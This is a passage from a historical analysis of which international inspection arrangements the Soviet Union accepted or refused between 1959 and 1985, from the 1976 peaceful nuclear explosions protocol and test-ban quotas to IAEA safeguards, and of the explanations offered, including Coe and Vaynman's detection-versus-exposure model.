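This was the kind of managed access the US Navy had wanted in Antarctica in 1961, but here both governments had agreed to it in writing. The Navy's draft would have protected all written material, whereas the 1976 rules protected only information that would reveal how the charge worked and required the host to hand over much other technical information. The other side could not publish that information, or the observers' measurements, without the host's consent.

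The measuring cable also posed a risk to the host. A nuclear explosion produces a sharp electromagnetic pulse, which a cable close to the charge tends to pick up. According to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a detailed analysis of that pulse would reveal sensitive information about the device's design and performance. Engineers could design recorders to ignore the pulse, as they did with the Los Alamos system, but Soviet engineers still had good reason to examine American recorders before and after an explosion.

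### Where the procedure could have failed

The most obvious weakness was that the bands depended on the host's announced yield. If Moscow announced a single charge of 140 kt and fired one of 200 kt, no cable would record the difference. Distant measurement would not settle the matter either, because American officials in the 1980s thought that a 150 kt explosion at a Soviet test site could appear to be anything from 75 to 300 kt. Large violations were still risky, since by the same estimate a 300 kt explosion had only about one chance in 40 of appearing legal. But a modest violation would have been very hard to prove. OTA and Lamb both also saw a danger that, if the two countries began to measure weapon tests with cables, one of them might exploit this gap by calling a weapon test peaceful.

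For group explosions, the measurement itself could be wrong. The formula came mainly from tests in Nevada and did not fit every kind of rock. Lamb describes a small explosion in loose sediment for which the formula gave only about 60 percent of the true yield. An error that large would make a 200 kt charge look like 120 kt. Larger explosions in harder rock might have given better results, and the observers' rock samples could have helped analysts adjust their calculations. But Soviet engineers set off peaceful explosions in many parts of the country, often far from any rock whose behaviour the Americans had measured. Neither side tried the method at the other's test site until 1988.

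A host might also falsify the cable reading. OTA warned that a large canister, or two explosions close together, could crush the cable in a way that registered only part of the yield. The protocol required special agreement for any canister longer than ten metres, but a ten-metre canister is still large when the measurement begins about 15 metres away. The observers could not look inside the canister to check that it held only one charge. However, distant stations would record the total for the whole group of explosions. If that total was far larger than the sum of the cable readings, the Americans would know that something was wrong, though not necessarily which charge had caused it.

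The two sides had also left some matters for later agreement, including the observers' routes, the sites of the seismic stations and the radio frequencies. On the Moon, a host could keep visitors out by raising endless difficulties and still carry on with its work. Here, delay would have hurt the host, because under the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) Soviet engineers could not lawfully fire a group of charges totalling more than 150 kt until the two sides had settled how to measure each one. This is probably the cleverest feature of the agreement, although it worked only for projects that Moscow badly wanted.

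The incentive was weaker once the charges were in the ground. The host alone controlled the firing, and the protocol did not specify whether it had to wait if the observers' instruments failed at the last moment. The two governments settled this only in the 1990 replacement protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes*. The new protocol allows the host to go ahead unless the host itself caused the failure. It also requires the two sides to agree on specific procedures before any group explosion above 150 kt, which suggests that they no longer considered the 1976 rules sufficient.

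If the Americans detected a violation, they could take their data to the Joint Consultative Commission, which the treaty created to discuss such disputes, but the commission could not impose a penalty.

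## Inspection on Soviet soil that Moscow offered between 1960 and 1985

The 1976 protocol was the most detailed inspection scheme Moscow had signed for its own territory, but Soviet negotiators had been offering visits inside the country since 1960. Several of these offers concerned weapons rather than civilian projects such as canals or gas wells. In each case Moscow tried to keep some control over the visitors.

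| Offer | Limits Moscow set | Could it refuse a visit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1960 | Three inspections a year, after suspicious instrument readings | Not within the quota | The West wanted 20 |
| Test ban, 1962–63 | Two or three inspections a year in earthquake zones; three automatic stations | Not specified | The West wanted seven of each |
| Test ban, 1977–80 | Ten seismic stations, if Britain also took ten | Yes, with reasons | Talks ended without a treaty |
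| Civil nuclear plants, 1982–85 | Only plants on a Soviet list | It could reject inspectors and remove plants | Inspections from August 1985 |
| Chemical weapons, 1982–84 | Regular visits mainly to places where states destroyed weapons | Yes, if the visit followed a suspicion | No treaty before 1985 |

### Three inspections a year

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries agreed on a technical plan for a ban on all nuclear tests, and talks on the ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. The plan called for 160 to 170 staffed control posts on land and ten ships, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. If the posts recorded a signal that might be a nuclear explosion, an international body could send a team to the site. Underground explosions were hard to identify because small earthquakes, which were common in the Soviet Union, produce similar signals.

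The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested fixing the number of inspections in advance. Soviet delegates then formally proposed an annual quota, as Eisenhower acknowledged in a 1959 letter to Khrushchev. On 26 July 1960, less than three months after the Soviet Union shot down the U-2, they proposed three inspections a year in each of the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain. Kokeyev and Androsov report that a team could have gone at any time and without hindrance if instruments had indicated a possible concealed explosion. The offer was in one respect more generous than the Seabed Treaty, because the host could not have turned the inspectors away.

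The United States and Britain wanted 20 inspections. To see why the number mattered, suppose instruments recorded 60 unexplained signals in a year, ten of them from secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which signals to investigate. Three visits would have a 43 percent chance of reaching at least one test, seven visits a 74 percent chance and 20 visits a 99 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious signals, so even a small quota might have deterred a long series of tests. It would have been much less likely to deter a single test.

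Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted inspections only to send "NATO spies" into the country, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The three-power talks ended the following January after 353 meetings.

### Two or three against seven

Soviet officials now argued that national instruments were enough. Seismic stations in many countries had recorded the American underground explosion "Gnome" in December 1961. Early in 1962 the Soviet Union set off its first underground explosion without announcing it, but the US Atomic Energy Commission detected and reported it. These were successes for distant monitoring, but they did not prove that every smaller explosion would be detected, or that analysts would recognise it as an explosion. American officials maintained that a state could conceal tests below five kilotons. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article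 in the Harvard Crimson, argued that advances in seismology had made this position look unwarranted.

The Soviet Union renewed its offer in a new form in late 1962. Scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of East–West meetings, had proposed automatic seismic stations known as "black boxes". In December the Soviet delegation in Geneva said it would accept three of them, in the Far East, the Altai mountains and Central Asia. Foreign experts could install the equipment and take the readings. Khrushchev also offered two or three inspections a year in earthquake zones. He wrote on 19 December that the end of the Cuban missile crisis made it possible to settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. When Kennedy asked for different sites for two of the stations, Khrushchev agreed.

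Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American figure. He wrote that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told Vasili Kuznetsov that two to four inspections would be enough. Washington denied this, and in April 1963 the State Department told its ambassador to say, if the question arose, that the United States had never meant to give that impression, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Khrushchev still thought inspections unnecessary, and his January letter had presented them as a concession to reach agreement. He would therefore have seen a request for more as a demand for a second concession for the same treaty.

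Washington had also reduced its demand from 20 inspections to ten and then seven. But the Western proposal included seven automatic stations, each open to eight visits a year by international inspectors. With the seven inspections, that made up to 63 foreign visits a year. Britain would have had no station and therefore no station visits.

Each inspection team could have searched 500 square kilometres, an area about 25 kilometres across. Seven searches would have covered roughly one part in 6,400 of Soviet territory. Khrushchev's complaint to McCloy in 1961 that inspectors would have "roamed" the whole country is therefore hard to believe, though even a small area could contain something secret.

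The two sides might have reduced this risk by agreeing on where most inspections would take place. Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, told Kennedy that 38 percent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and 35 percent in Kamchatka. Most false alarms would therefore come from two small, remote areas in the far east. American officials had offered several times to take this into account when allocating inspections, but neither government had followed up with a specific plan, and the negotiators concentrated on the total number of inspections.

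By the spring of 1963 the two sides were close on the total number of inspections. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that April, said that the United States and Britain were believed to have offered 30 over seven years. The Soviet offer of three a year would have made 21 over the same period, but Khrushchev had by then hinted that he might withdraw it.

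On 2 July 1963 the Soviet government said it would accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States and Britain had proposed such a ban the previous August and agreed that it needed no inspection. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. It provides for no inspectors and does not mention national technical means of verification. It left the signatories free to test underground.

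Kokeyev and Androsov blame Western demands for the failure to ban all tests, but admit that their own government's reluctance to be more open contributed. They calculate that a compromise of 11 or 12 inspections a year, about halfway between the 1960 figures, would have led to more than 300 visits by 1990. If the press report was right, a compromise in 1963 would have required far fewer. The remaining difference between the two sides was too small for seismology alone to explain the failure. Khrushchev thought the Americans had raised their demands, while Kennedy needed a number he could defend to a sceptical Senate.

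### Ten seismic stations each

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened new talks on a full test ban in July 1977. They dropped the earlier dispute over a quota of inspections and agreed that a state that suspected a test could ask to inspect the site, giving its reasons and its seismic data. The other state could accept, or refuse and explain why. In their joint report of July 1980, the three governments called their agreement on these terms an important achievement.

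Moscow had replaced a limit on the number of visits with a right to refuse them. The West did not clearly gain from this. Under the 1960 offer, American inspectors could have insisted on three visits a year, whereas under the new terms they could have asked as often as they liked and never been admitted. The advantage was that a refusal would arouse suspicion, and the refusing government would have to defend it publicly or at least to the other parties.

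Washington also wanted ten high-quality seismic stations in the Soviet Union and ten in the United States, with foreign staff helping to install and service them. Moscow considered the stations unnecessary but said it would accept ten if Britain did too. In 1963 it had been willing to accept only three. Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, called the Soviet acceptance of ten "the most intrusive verification arrangement in any arms control agreement to date" in an April 1979 letter to the British foreign secretary, which the U.S. Department of State has reproduced.

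Britain would accept only one seismic station. It objected that the rest had no technical purpose because it tested its weapons in Nevada. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office file *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty national seismic stations* (1979) shows that officials thought they could find nine other harmless sites, although the ground at some was so noisy that a station there would improve Soviet detection only within a few tens of kilometres. Soviet diplomats had indicated that they would consider alternative sites and that they cared less about technical merit than about "equal obligations".

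The Soviet demand was reciprocal in law but unequal in practice, because ten stations would have been thinly scattered across the Soviet Union, whereas Britain would have had to fit ten into its own small territory and its remaining colonies. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a British paper of January 1979, asked ministers how to answer Moscow and which department should pay. According to the FCO file, officials thought that about six Soviet stations, rather than ten, would be acceptable for a treaty with an initial term of three years, but feared that a smaller number would make it harder for the United States to ratify.

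Vance privately concluded that Britain would probably have to move more than halfway towards the Soviet position. Kingman Brewster, the American ambassador in London, advised him not to press the point just before a general election, because a new government might learn that Washington had sided with Moscow. Vance agreed to wait. Brewster also predicted that the Conservatives would first want to be sure a test ban did not threaten Britain's future as a nuclear power. The Conservatives, led by Margaret Thatcher, won on 4 May 1979.

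In the Soviet account, the West rejected a fair offer of equal treatment, the talks stalled, and the Americans broke them off in November 1980. The private American record supports the first part of this account, since Vance saw the number of British stations as the immediate obstacle in spring 1979. Western explanations vary. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, links the collapse to the change of administration in Washington. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, an article on seismic monitoring, treats doubts about verification as the main obstacle in both 1963 and 1980.

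It is unclear whether British consent would have produced a treaty. In their joint report of 1980, the three governments acknowledged that they still had considerable work to do in major areas. Moscow could also have dropped its demand for stations it knew had little technical use. By insisting on equality, it lost a full test ban that it said it wanted, though it might reasonably have asked why one nuclear power should accept less monitoring than the other two.

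### Civil reactors on a Soviet list

In 1982 the Soviet Union offered to open some of its civil nuclear plants to IAEA inspection. By then Britain, the United States and France already had such agreements in force. Gromyko had dismissed the idea in 1967.

Moscow had also let the agency's people into a Soviet power station before. The IAEA Bulletin's *Close-up on safeguards training* (1985) describes five courses for new inspectors held in the Soviet Union since 1979, attended by 74 trainees from 24 countries. At the Novo-Voronezh power station they audited simulated records and measured fresh and used fuel with their own instruments. The visits verified nothing, because the trainees were invited students and the records were not real, but they gave Soviet officials several years' experience of foreign inspectors working in a reactor building.

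The Soviet Union signed its safeguards agreement on 21 February 1985, 18 days before Gorbachev became leader. Under the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985), Moscow drew up a list of plants and the agency chose which of them to inspect. At those plants, inspectors would use the same procedures as in countries without nuclear weapons. However, Moscow kept several ways to limit them:

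- It could add plants to the list or remove them as it saw fit.
- It could withdraw nuclear material from a plant by notifying the agency, which ended safeguards on that material.
- It had to consent to each inspector, although the agency's board could take up repeated refusals that impeded inspections.
- It could keep especially sensitive design information on Soviet premises, where inspectors could examine it.

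Either side could also end the agreement on six months' notice if, after consultation, it considered that the agreement no longer served its purpose.

The right to withdraw material changed what an inspection could prove. A fuel assembly missing from a Bulgarian power station might have been evidence of a secret weapons programme, but one missing from a listed Soviet station would have been a breach only if Moscow had failed to give notice. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and could lawfully make more, so inspectors were not there to stop it. The agreement describes the offer as "an act of good will", meant to encourage other countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards.

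The agreement entered into force on 10 June 1985, and the first inspection took place that August. The IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1985* (1986) lists two Soviet facilities under safeguards at year's end: the fifth unit at Novo-Voronezh and the IR-8 research reactor in Moscow. The Soviet Union then had 51 operating power reactors. Two sites was a very small share, but the agency was inspecting only ten facilities across all the nuclear-weapon states, partly because it had little reason to spend its budget in those states.

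Andranik Petrosyants, the head of the Soviet atomic energy committee, told the IAEA's General Conference in September that his government had shown "the maximum flexibility" over the choice of inspectors and the amount of inspection. The agency's *Record of the Two Hundred and Seventieth Plenary Meeting* (1986) shows that Japan welcomed the Soviet decision but wanted every civil plant in the nuclear-weapon states under safeguards. At the same meeting, India objected to any system that divided countries into two classes and legitimised the weapons of one, an objection that inspecting a few Soviet reactors could not meet.

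Only this offer led to inspections on Soviet territory, and of all Moscow's offers it had the least bearing on Soviet weapons. The visits show that the arrangement worked, but they came five months after Gorbachev took office, so the older leaders who negotiated it never had to receive an inspector under it.

### Watching the destruction of chemical weapons

Chemical weapons were a harder case, because a ban would have required the Soviet Union to destroy weapons it possessed. In the early 1970s Moscow wanted each government to police its own compliance and complaints to go to the UN Security Council. In 1973 the Soviet Union and its allies accepted that some international procedures could supplement national ones. Many other governments considered this insufficient, and on-site inspection remained the main disagreement.

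In June 1982 the Soviet delegation presented a new outline of a chemical weapons treaty at a special session of the UN General Assembly. Kokeyev and Androsov point to two changes. Inspectors would regularly visit the places where states destroyed their stocks and the plants that made small amounts of the most poisonous chemicals for permitted purposes. A state that suspected another of a breach could ask for an inspection, but the other could refuse. In February 1984 the Soviet delegation in Geneva went further and said it was willing to consider the permanent presence of inspectors while a state destroyed its weapons.

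These proposals kept the old Soviet position on retained weapons, so McCloy's 1961 objection still applied, because inspectors at a destruction plant could not tell how many shells remained in a depot elsewhere. Until 1987, Moscow did not propose to declare where its stores were.

The United States answered in April 1984 with a draft treaty that went to the other extreme. It would have allowed inspectors into military sites and other places a government owned or controlled, at very short notice and without a right of refusal. Soviet diplomats objected that this was unequal, because the state owned all Soviet industry while private companies owned most American chemical plants. The complaint had some merit, but opening private plants on the same terms could have met it. The larger dispute was over whether a state suspected of violating the treaty could keep inspectors out, and Moscow gave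 way on that only after 1985.

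## Why these cases and not others

Between December 1959 and February 1985 the Soviet Union signed six agreements that provided for some kind of inspection. The usual explanations each point to a single feature, such as the low military value of the places inspected or the narrow limits on the inspectors. Most of these explanations are harder to defend when the proposals Moscow refused are considered alongside the agreements it signed, because a feature common to both groups cannot explain why it accepted one and refused the other.

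### Accepted and refused arrangements

Several of the refusals concerned aerial photography, nuclear tests, spacecraft and chemical weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) discusses two more. In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing numbers, with extensive inspection on each other's territory. In talks on land-based intermediate-range missiles between 1980 and 1983, the United States asked for access to almost any site connected with them.

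| Arrangement | Moscow's answer | On Soviet territory? | Right or consent? | In force? | Used on a Soviet site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Accepted | No | Right | 1961 | Yes, from 1964 |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Accepted | No | Right, after notice | 1967 | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Accepted | No | Right, under agreements with the IAEA | 1970 | No, but used in allied countries |
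| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Accepted | No | Consent | 1972 | No known case |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, 1976 | Accepted | Yes | Right above 150 kt | 1990, with a new protocol | No |
| Safeguards agreement, 1985 | Accepted | Yes | Right, at plants Moscow listed | 1985 | Yes, from August 1985 |
| Open Skies flights, 1955 | Refused | Yes | Right | No | No |
| Checks on spacecraft before launch, 1960–63 | Refused | Yes | Right | No | No |
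| Seven test-ban inspections a year, 1963 | Refused | Yes | Right | No | No |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Refused | Yes | Right | No | No |
| Access to Moon bases "at all times", 1966 | Refused | No | Right | No | No |
| Wide access to missile sites, 1980–83 | Refused | Yes | Right | No | No |
| Chemical weapons inspections without refusal, 1984 | Refused | Yes | Right | No | No |

Six of the seven proposals the Soviet Union refused would have given foreigners a right to enter or fly over its territory, whereas none of the first four agreements did.

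### Low military value

A government risks little by allowing inspection where it has nothing worth hiding. This was true of Antarctica, and also of the Moon and the ocean floor, where neither superpower was eager to put the banned weapons. IAEA inspectors who visited power stations in Eastern Europe learned nothing there about Soviet missiles.

The 1976 treaty is harder to explain this way. Its observers would have stood near working nuclear charges, whose design was among the Soviet Union's most closely guarded secrets. Moscow also offered inspections in 1960 under a nuclear test ban, which would have directly restricted its weapons programme.

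Low military value did not always lead to inspection, either. In July 1979 the Soviet Union and the United States jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and which neither country is known to have deployed. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, states would have checked on each other by consulting, calling on a committee of experts to establish the facts, and taking complaints to the UN Security Council. The draft gave nobody a right to visit a suspected site. A 1977 convention against altering the environment as a method of war, also drafted by the two superpowers, has much the same procedure.

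These two texts were joint work, so they are not Soviet refusals. They suggest that inspection is easier to accept when the weapons are unimportant, but that the other side then has less reason to ask for it.

The explanation also depends on whose military value is meant. Moscow wanted inspectors in West Germany's nuclear industry because that industry mattered a great deal to Soviet security, and it found inspection acceptable because the Soviet Union itself had little to hide there.

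### Narrow scope

Moscow may have accepted these inspections because they covered one activity at a few places and left everything else closed. The two agreements that applied to Soviet territory fit this explanation closely. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions gave observers the right to attend only group explosions above 150 kt, and under the 1985 safeguards agreement Moscow chose which nuclear plants to list for inspection.

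The Antarctic Treaty is the opposite case, since it opened an entire continent. Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also broad within their field.

Some of the refused proposals were narrow. Seven test-ban inspections a year would have covered a tiny fraction of Soviet territory, and inspectors could have gone only where instruments had recorded something suspicious. The Soviet government was wary even of arrangements that involved no visitors. In 1965 Sweden suggested a "detection club", whose members would pool their earthquake records to help identify secret nuclear tests. The Soviet Union said in August 1966 that it would consider such an exchange, provided that it did not oblige members to accept international inspection.

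Narrow scope therefore mattered mainly for inspections on Soviet territory. Moscow accepted broad access in Antarctica and to other countries' civil nuclear industries. For its own territory, it signed only agreements that let it decide where foreigners would go, either directly or through its choice of projects.

### A site outside Soviet territory

Location could explain all the agreements signed from 1959 to 1971, since each allowed inspection only outside Soviet territory. This explanation is also consistent with the doctrine that Soviet diplomats had defended since the 1940s, because a foreign inspector at Mirny or in Bulgaria could not find a missile base in the Urals.

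Secrecy was probably not the only reason territory mattered. A secret paper prepared for the American disarmament agency in 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite in their online appendix, ranked the danger of revealing targets first among Soviet objections. Second on its list was the leadership's dislike of any authority on Soviet soil that it did not control, particularly one meant to limit what the government could do. This objection would have applied even if inspectors learned nothing.

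But the Soviet Union was sometimes willing to accept inspection on its own territory. In 1960 it offered three inspections a year there, which it could not have refused, and by 1976 it had signed a treaty that allowed observers. Distance from Soviet territory did not always lead to free access either, because Soviet diplomats would not give visitors to Moon bases the freedom that observers had in Antarctica.

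The Soviet Union may have accepted inspection more readily in Antarctica than on the Moon because of what it expected to bring to each. Its polar stations contained living quarters and scientific instruments, while a lunar base would have contained some of its most advanced spacecraft, built by the same industry that built its missiles. This is an inference, since the Soviet delegation spoke of the safety of astronauts, but it would explain why the Moon's distance from Soviet territory did less to make inspection acceptable.

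### Little chance of use

Governments can promise access more easily if they do not expect anyone to ask for it. The Moon is the clearest example, followed closely by the ocean floor. The 1976 treaty guaranteed observers for the largest group explosions, but no such explosions took place.

This explanation depends too much on hindsight. In 1967 both superpowers were trying to put people on the Moon, and a government drafting rules for the next ten years could not rule out that someone would build a station there. In 1976 Soviet engineers still wanted to dig a canal with large groups of nuclear charges, and Moscow bargained for a higher limit on their total yield than the Americans first offered, presumably because it hoped to carry out such explosions.

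Antarctica contradicts the explanation. The Soviet Union knew that the United States considered inspection essential, and the first American team reached a Soviet station less than three years after the treaty took effect. IAEA inspectors worked regularly in the allied countries and first visited a Soviet plant two months after the 1985 agreement entered into force.

### A benefit Moscow wanted

In most of the six cases, Moscow accepted inspection in return for something it valued. It gained a secure position in Antarctica, a space treaty with the scope it preferred, controls on West Germany, and permission for large engineering explosions. The seabed agreement was a smaller bargain, and the 1985 safeguards agreement brought it mainly political credit.

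This explanation is weak because it fits almost any signed treaty. Governments rarely sign agreements that offer them nothing, so a historian can always find a benefit afterwards. A stricter and more useful test is whether Moscow could have had the benefit without the inspection. It could not have had large group explosions, because Washington would not have agreed to them without instruments beside each charge. American negotiators also had orders not to sign the Antarctic treaty without inspection. Inspection was less closely tied to the benefit in the space treaty, where access was one item in a wider exchange of concessions.

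Nuclear testing shows that a desired benefit was not enough to secure Soviet agreement on inspection. Soviet governments had called for an end to tests since 1955 and said repeatedly that they wanted a treaty, yet in 1963 they would accept no more than two or three inspections a year to get one. They may have wanted a complete ban less than they claimed, since their own scientists had weapons to develop.

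Inspection was not always the deciding issue. The 1979 Moon Agreement also allowed each party to visit the others' lunar installations. The Soviet Union did not sign it, for reasons that Kokeyev and Androsov say had nothing to do with control.

### The approach of strategic parity

Strategic parity means rough equality between the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. Kokeyev and Androsov date it to about 1970. If the Soviet Union refused inspectors because it was weaker, it should have become more willing to admit them as it caught up.

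There is good evidence that military weakness was at first one reason the Soviet Union refused inspection. In American Heritage's *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, Sergei Khrushchev recalled that his father, Nikita, rejected Open Skies because he feared the flights would reveal how weak the country was and tempt Washington to attack. By his account, the Soviet Union had 426 nuclear warheads in 1956 and the United States had nearly eleven times as many. In another article for American Heritage, he wrote that the Soviet secret was that "they had nothing to hide".

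This differs a little from the official objection, which was that photographs would show the Americans where to aim. Khrushchev was also bluffing about the size of his arsenal. On a visit to Britain in April 1956 he told his hosts how many warheads it would take to destroy their island and added that he had plenty. Inspectors might have discovered the bluff as well as finding the bases. Sergei Khrushchev's recollections, written decades later, are weaker evidence than a record made at the time, but they agree with the known imbalance in weapons. He also wrote that his father opposed later inspections for the same reason.

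The dates fit the rest of the argument poorly. Moscow accepted the freest inspection of the whole period in 1959, when it was far behind, and it offered compulsory test-ban inspections the following year. After parity it was often less forthcoming:

- Its 1975 draft treaty for a complete test ban relied on national technical means, exchanges of seismic data and complaints to the Security Council.
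- In the test-ban talks of 1977 to 1980, it accepted inspections only on terms that let the host refuse them.
- Its 1981 draft treaty against weapons in space had no international procedure for verification at all. Kokeyev and Androsov admit that the measures fell short of the treaty's aims.

Other developments point the other way, including the 1976 treaty and the ten seismic stations that Moscow was later willing to accept. Parity seems to have removed a reason for refusing inspectors, but it didn't give Moscow a reason to admit them. American satellites had also partly weakened the case for refusal. By SALT I they could reliably photograph fixed missile silos, so an inspector who confirmed a silo's position would no longer have revealed much.

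### The verdict of two Soviet officials

Kokeyev and Androsov write that in the 1960s and 1970s governments agreed on principles of verification only when no one was likely to apply them soon, as on the Moon, or when the checks did not directly affect the nuclear powers, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Otherwise both sides had to settle for national technical means, as in the SALT agreements.

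The Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence for this judgement. As Kokeyev and Androsov point out, it does not even provide for international checks on whether nuclear powers keep their promise not to transfer weapons to others.

The two men were officials of a reforming government, and they described the change after 1985 as a revolution. The less significant the earlier agreements seemed, the greater that revolution appeared. Their criticism of past Soviet policy was close to the official line in 1990, so it no longer took courage. They also accused Western governments of often using Soviet reluctance as a pretext to delay talks.

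Kokeyev and Androsov write that national technical means were the only practicable form of verification in the two decades they discuss. Antarctica is hard to reconcile with that claim. The Antarctic Treaty dates from just before the period, in 1959, but American observers repeatedly visited Soviet stations during it, and Kokeyev and Androsov themselves call the Antarctic system one of "essentially unlimited control". Their claim can be right only about the control of weapons that the superpowers actually possessed.

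The 1976 treaty is a more serious difficulty for the two officials' verdict, because it would have put American observers beside Soviet nuclear charges on Soviet soil. It is hard to say that this did not directly affect a nuclear power. The officials treat the treaty as a forerunner of later inspection and as evidence that governments could already have agreed on stricter verification in the 1970s. Their verdict therefore describes the inspections that took place better than it describes what Moscow was willing to sign.

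They judge Soviet caution understandable before parity and "an anachronism" afterwards. This criticizes the policy but does not explain why the refusals lasted so long. Their explanation is that each government saw every question as part of its rivalry with the other, and that the harder one side pressed its ideas, the more the other resisted.

Eduard Shevardnadze, who became foreign minister in 1985, gave a less flattering answer in his memoirs. Coe and Vaynman quote him as calling the opposition to inspection basically "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". They take him to mean failings that would have embarrassed the military leadership, such as disorganised units, more than weaknesses an enemy could use. Shevardnadze was another reformer and had quarrelled with the generals, but if he was right, they had a reason to keep inspectors out that parity could not remove.

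### Detection against exposure

Coe and Vaynman offer a theory that brings several of these explanations together. They argue that because weapons are expensive, two rivals should often prefer an agreement that saves both of them money and leaves the balance between them unchanged. Such agreements are rare, and in their view fear of cheating does not fully explain why, because a state can prove that it is complying by opening its territory. They attribute the rarity to the risk that this access could also reveal secrets that would help the other side in a war or an arms race.

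In their model, one state might build weapons and another might monitor it. In each round the first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm in secret. The second can keep the bargain or abandon it for war or an arms race, and what it has learned from monitoring may improve its prospects if it does. An agreement that needs inspectors is possible only when

*openness needed to deter cheating ≤ openness allowed ≤ greatest openness that is safe*

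If the figure on the left is larger than the one on the right, no level of inspection can satisfy both sides. If inspection reveals nothing of military use, it has no upper limit, and some level of access will always support an agreement. In the model this holds even when cheating would bring a large advantage, because close enough inspection would expose it at once.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the same inspection can be acceptable in one place and not in another. Suppose a country has 50 missiles hidden around a base. If its rival attacked without knowing where they were, it would destroy 30 and leave 20 to strike back. Suppose also that the rival would be tempted to attack only if it expected fewer than ten to survive.

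The two countries agree on a limit that bans further missiles, both at the base and at a remote polar station. Hiding an extra missile would be worth 7 points to the host if nobody found it and would cost 3 points if inspectors did. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

*3p ≥ 7(1 − p)*, or *p ≥ 0.7*

The inspectors therefore need at least a 70 percent chance of finding the missile, and the host needs at least ten of its own missiles to remain safe.

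| Access | Chance of detecting an extra missile | Missiles surviving an attack after inspection of the station | Missiles surviving an attack after inspection of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Short escorted visit | 50% | 20 | 12 |
| Free access | 80% | 20 | 4 |

With free access to the polar station, inspectors can detect violations as reliably as they need to without learning anything about the 50 missiles, which are elsewhere. At the base, free access would leave only four missiles able to survive an attack. A short escorted visit would leave 12, which is enough to keep the host safe, but would miss half of all violations. Neither kind of visit to the base provides both adequate detection and safety for the host, so the host can refuse inspection there even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

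The example also shows two ways to solve this problem. If better satellites raised the chance of detection from 20 to 75 percent, nobody would need to visit the base. Coe and Vaynman explain SALT I this way, since it limited missile launchers that satellites could count. Alternatively, the two sides could find a method that detects violations without revealing where the missiles are. The cable in the 1976 treaty was designed on the same principle, measuring the power of a charge while the device stayed hidden in its canister.

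The theory explains much of the pattern in the Soviet agreements, because low military value, a distant site and narrow scope all reduced what an inspector might learn by accident. It also fits American behaviour. The United States refused entry to seabed installations, where Soviet inspectors might have examined its submarine detectors. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials privately worried that inspections under the 1964 freeze would reveal details of American warheads.

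They use the Antarctic Treaty to argue that Moscow did not reject inspection elsewhere out of ideology or because the idea was unfamiliar. That conclusion seems right, although their appendix mistakenly places the Antarctic inspections on Soviet territory. The appendix also says that the Soviet Union accepted no agreement with inspections at home before the late 1980s, but it signed two, one on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976 and one on nuclear safeguards in 1985. Both agreements fit the theory, since the first protected the design of the explosive charges and the second applied to civil reactors.

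The test-ban talks of 1963 fit the model less well. A few more inspections in remote earthquake zones would have revealed very little about Soviet missiles, especially if the two sides had agreed on the areas beforehand. Khrushchev's belief that Washington had increased its demands explains the deadlock better than any added danger in going from three inspections to seven. Shevardnadze's remark raises another problem. The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, but an army may want to hide its disorder even when revealing it would do the country no harm.

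Vaynman has since developed an explanation based on domestic politics. Her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible and affect how intrusive it is. Soviet history gives this limited support. Moscow negotiated its safeguards agreement during a period when three leaders died in less than two and a half years. But it signed four of the other five agreements under Leonid Brezhnev, whose hold on power was fairly secure. Uncertainty about American politics might still have contributed to those agreements.

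### Equal rights and unequal burdens

Equal legal rights cannot explain why Moscow accepted some inspection arrangements and rejected others. Soviet diplomats often demanded reciprocity, and many of the arrangements they accepted gave both sides the same rights, but so did most of the American proposals they refused. Under Open Skies, for example, Soviet aircraft could have photographed the United States.

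Moscow did not always insist on reciprocal inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but not in the Soviet Union. In 1985 Moscow opened civil nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency without formally requiring any other country to do the same, although the other nuclear powers with such agreements had already opened theirs.

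Identical rights can also impose very different burdens. In the numerical example, suppose the rival's missile positions were already public knowledge. Free access to its bases would reveal nothing new, while the same access to the first country's bases would reduce that country's surviving missiles from 20 to four.

American officials made similar comparisons. In a 1951 estimate quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA considered what each side would learn if inspectors counted both countries' forces and weapons. It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, which the Soviets then knew little about. The United States would gain more incidental information, such as the state of the economy and the quality of training, because Soviet society was so closed.

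| Arrangement | Legal terms | Who would have carried more of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Open Skies | The same for both | The Soviet Union, which had more to conceal |
| Antarctic Treaty | The same for both | The Soviet Union, which received American inspectors before 1985 but sent none of its own |
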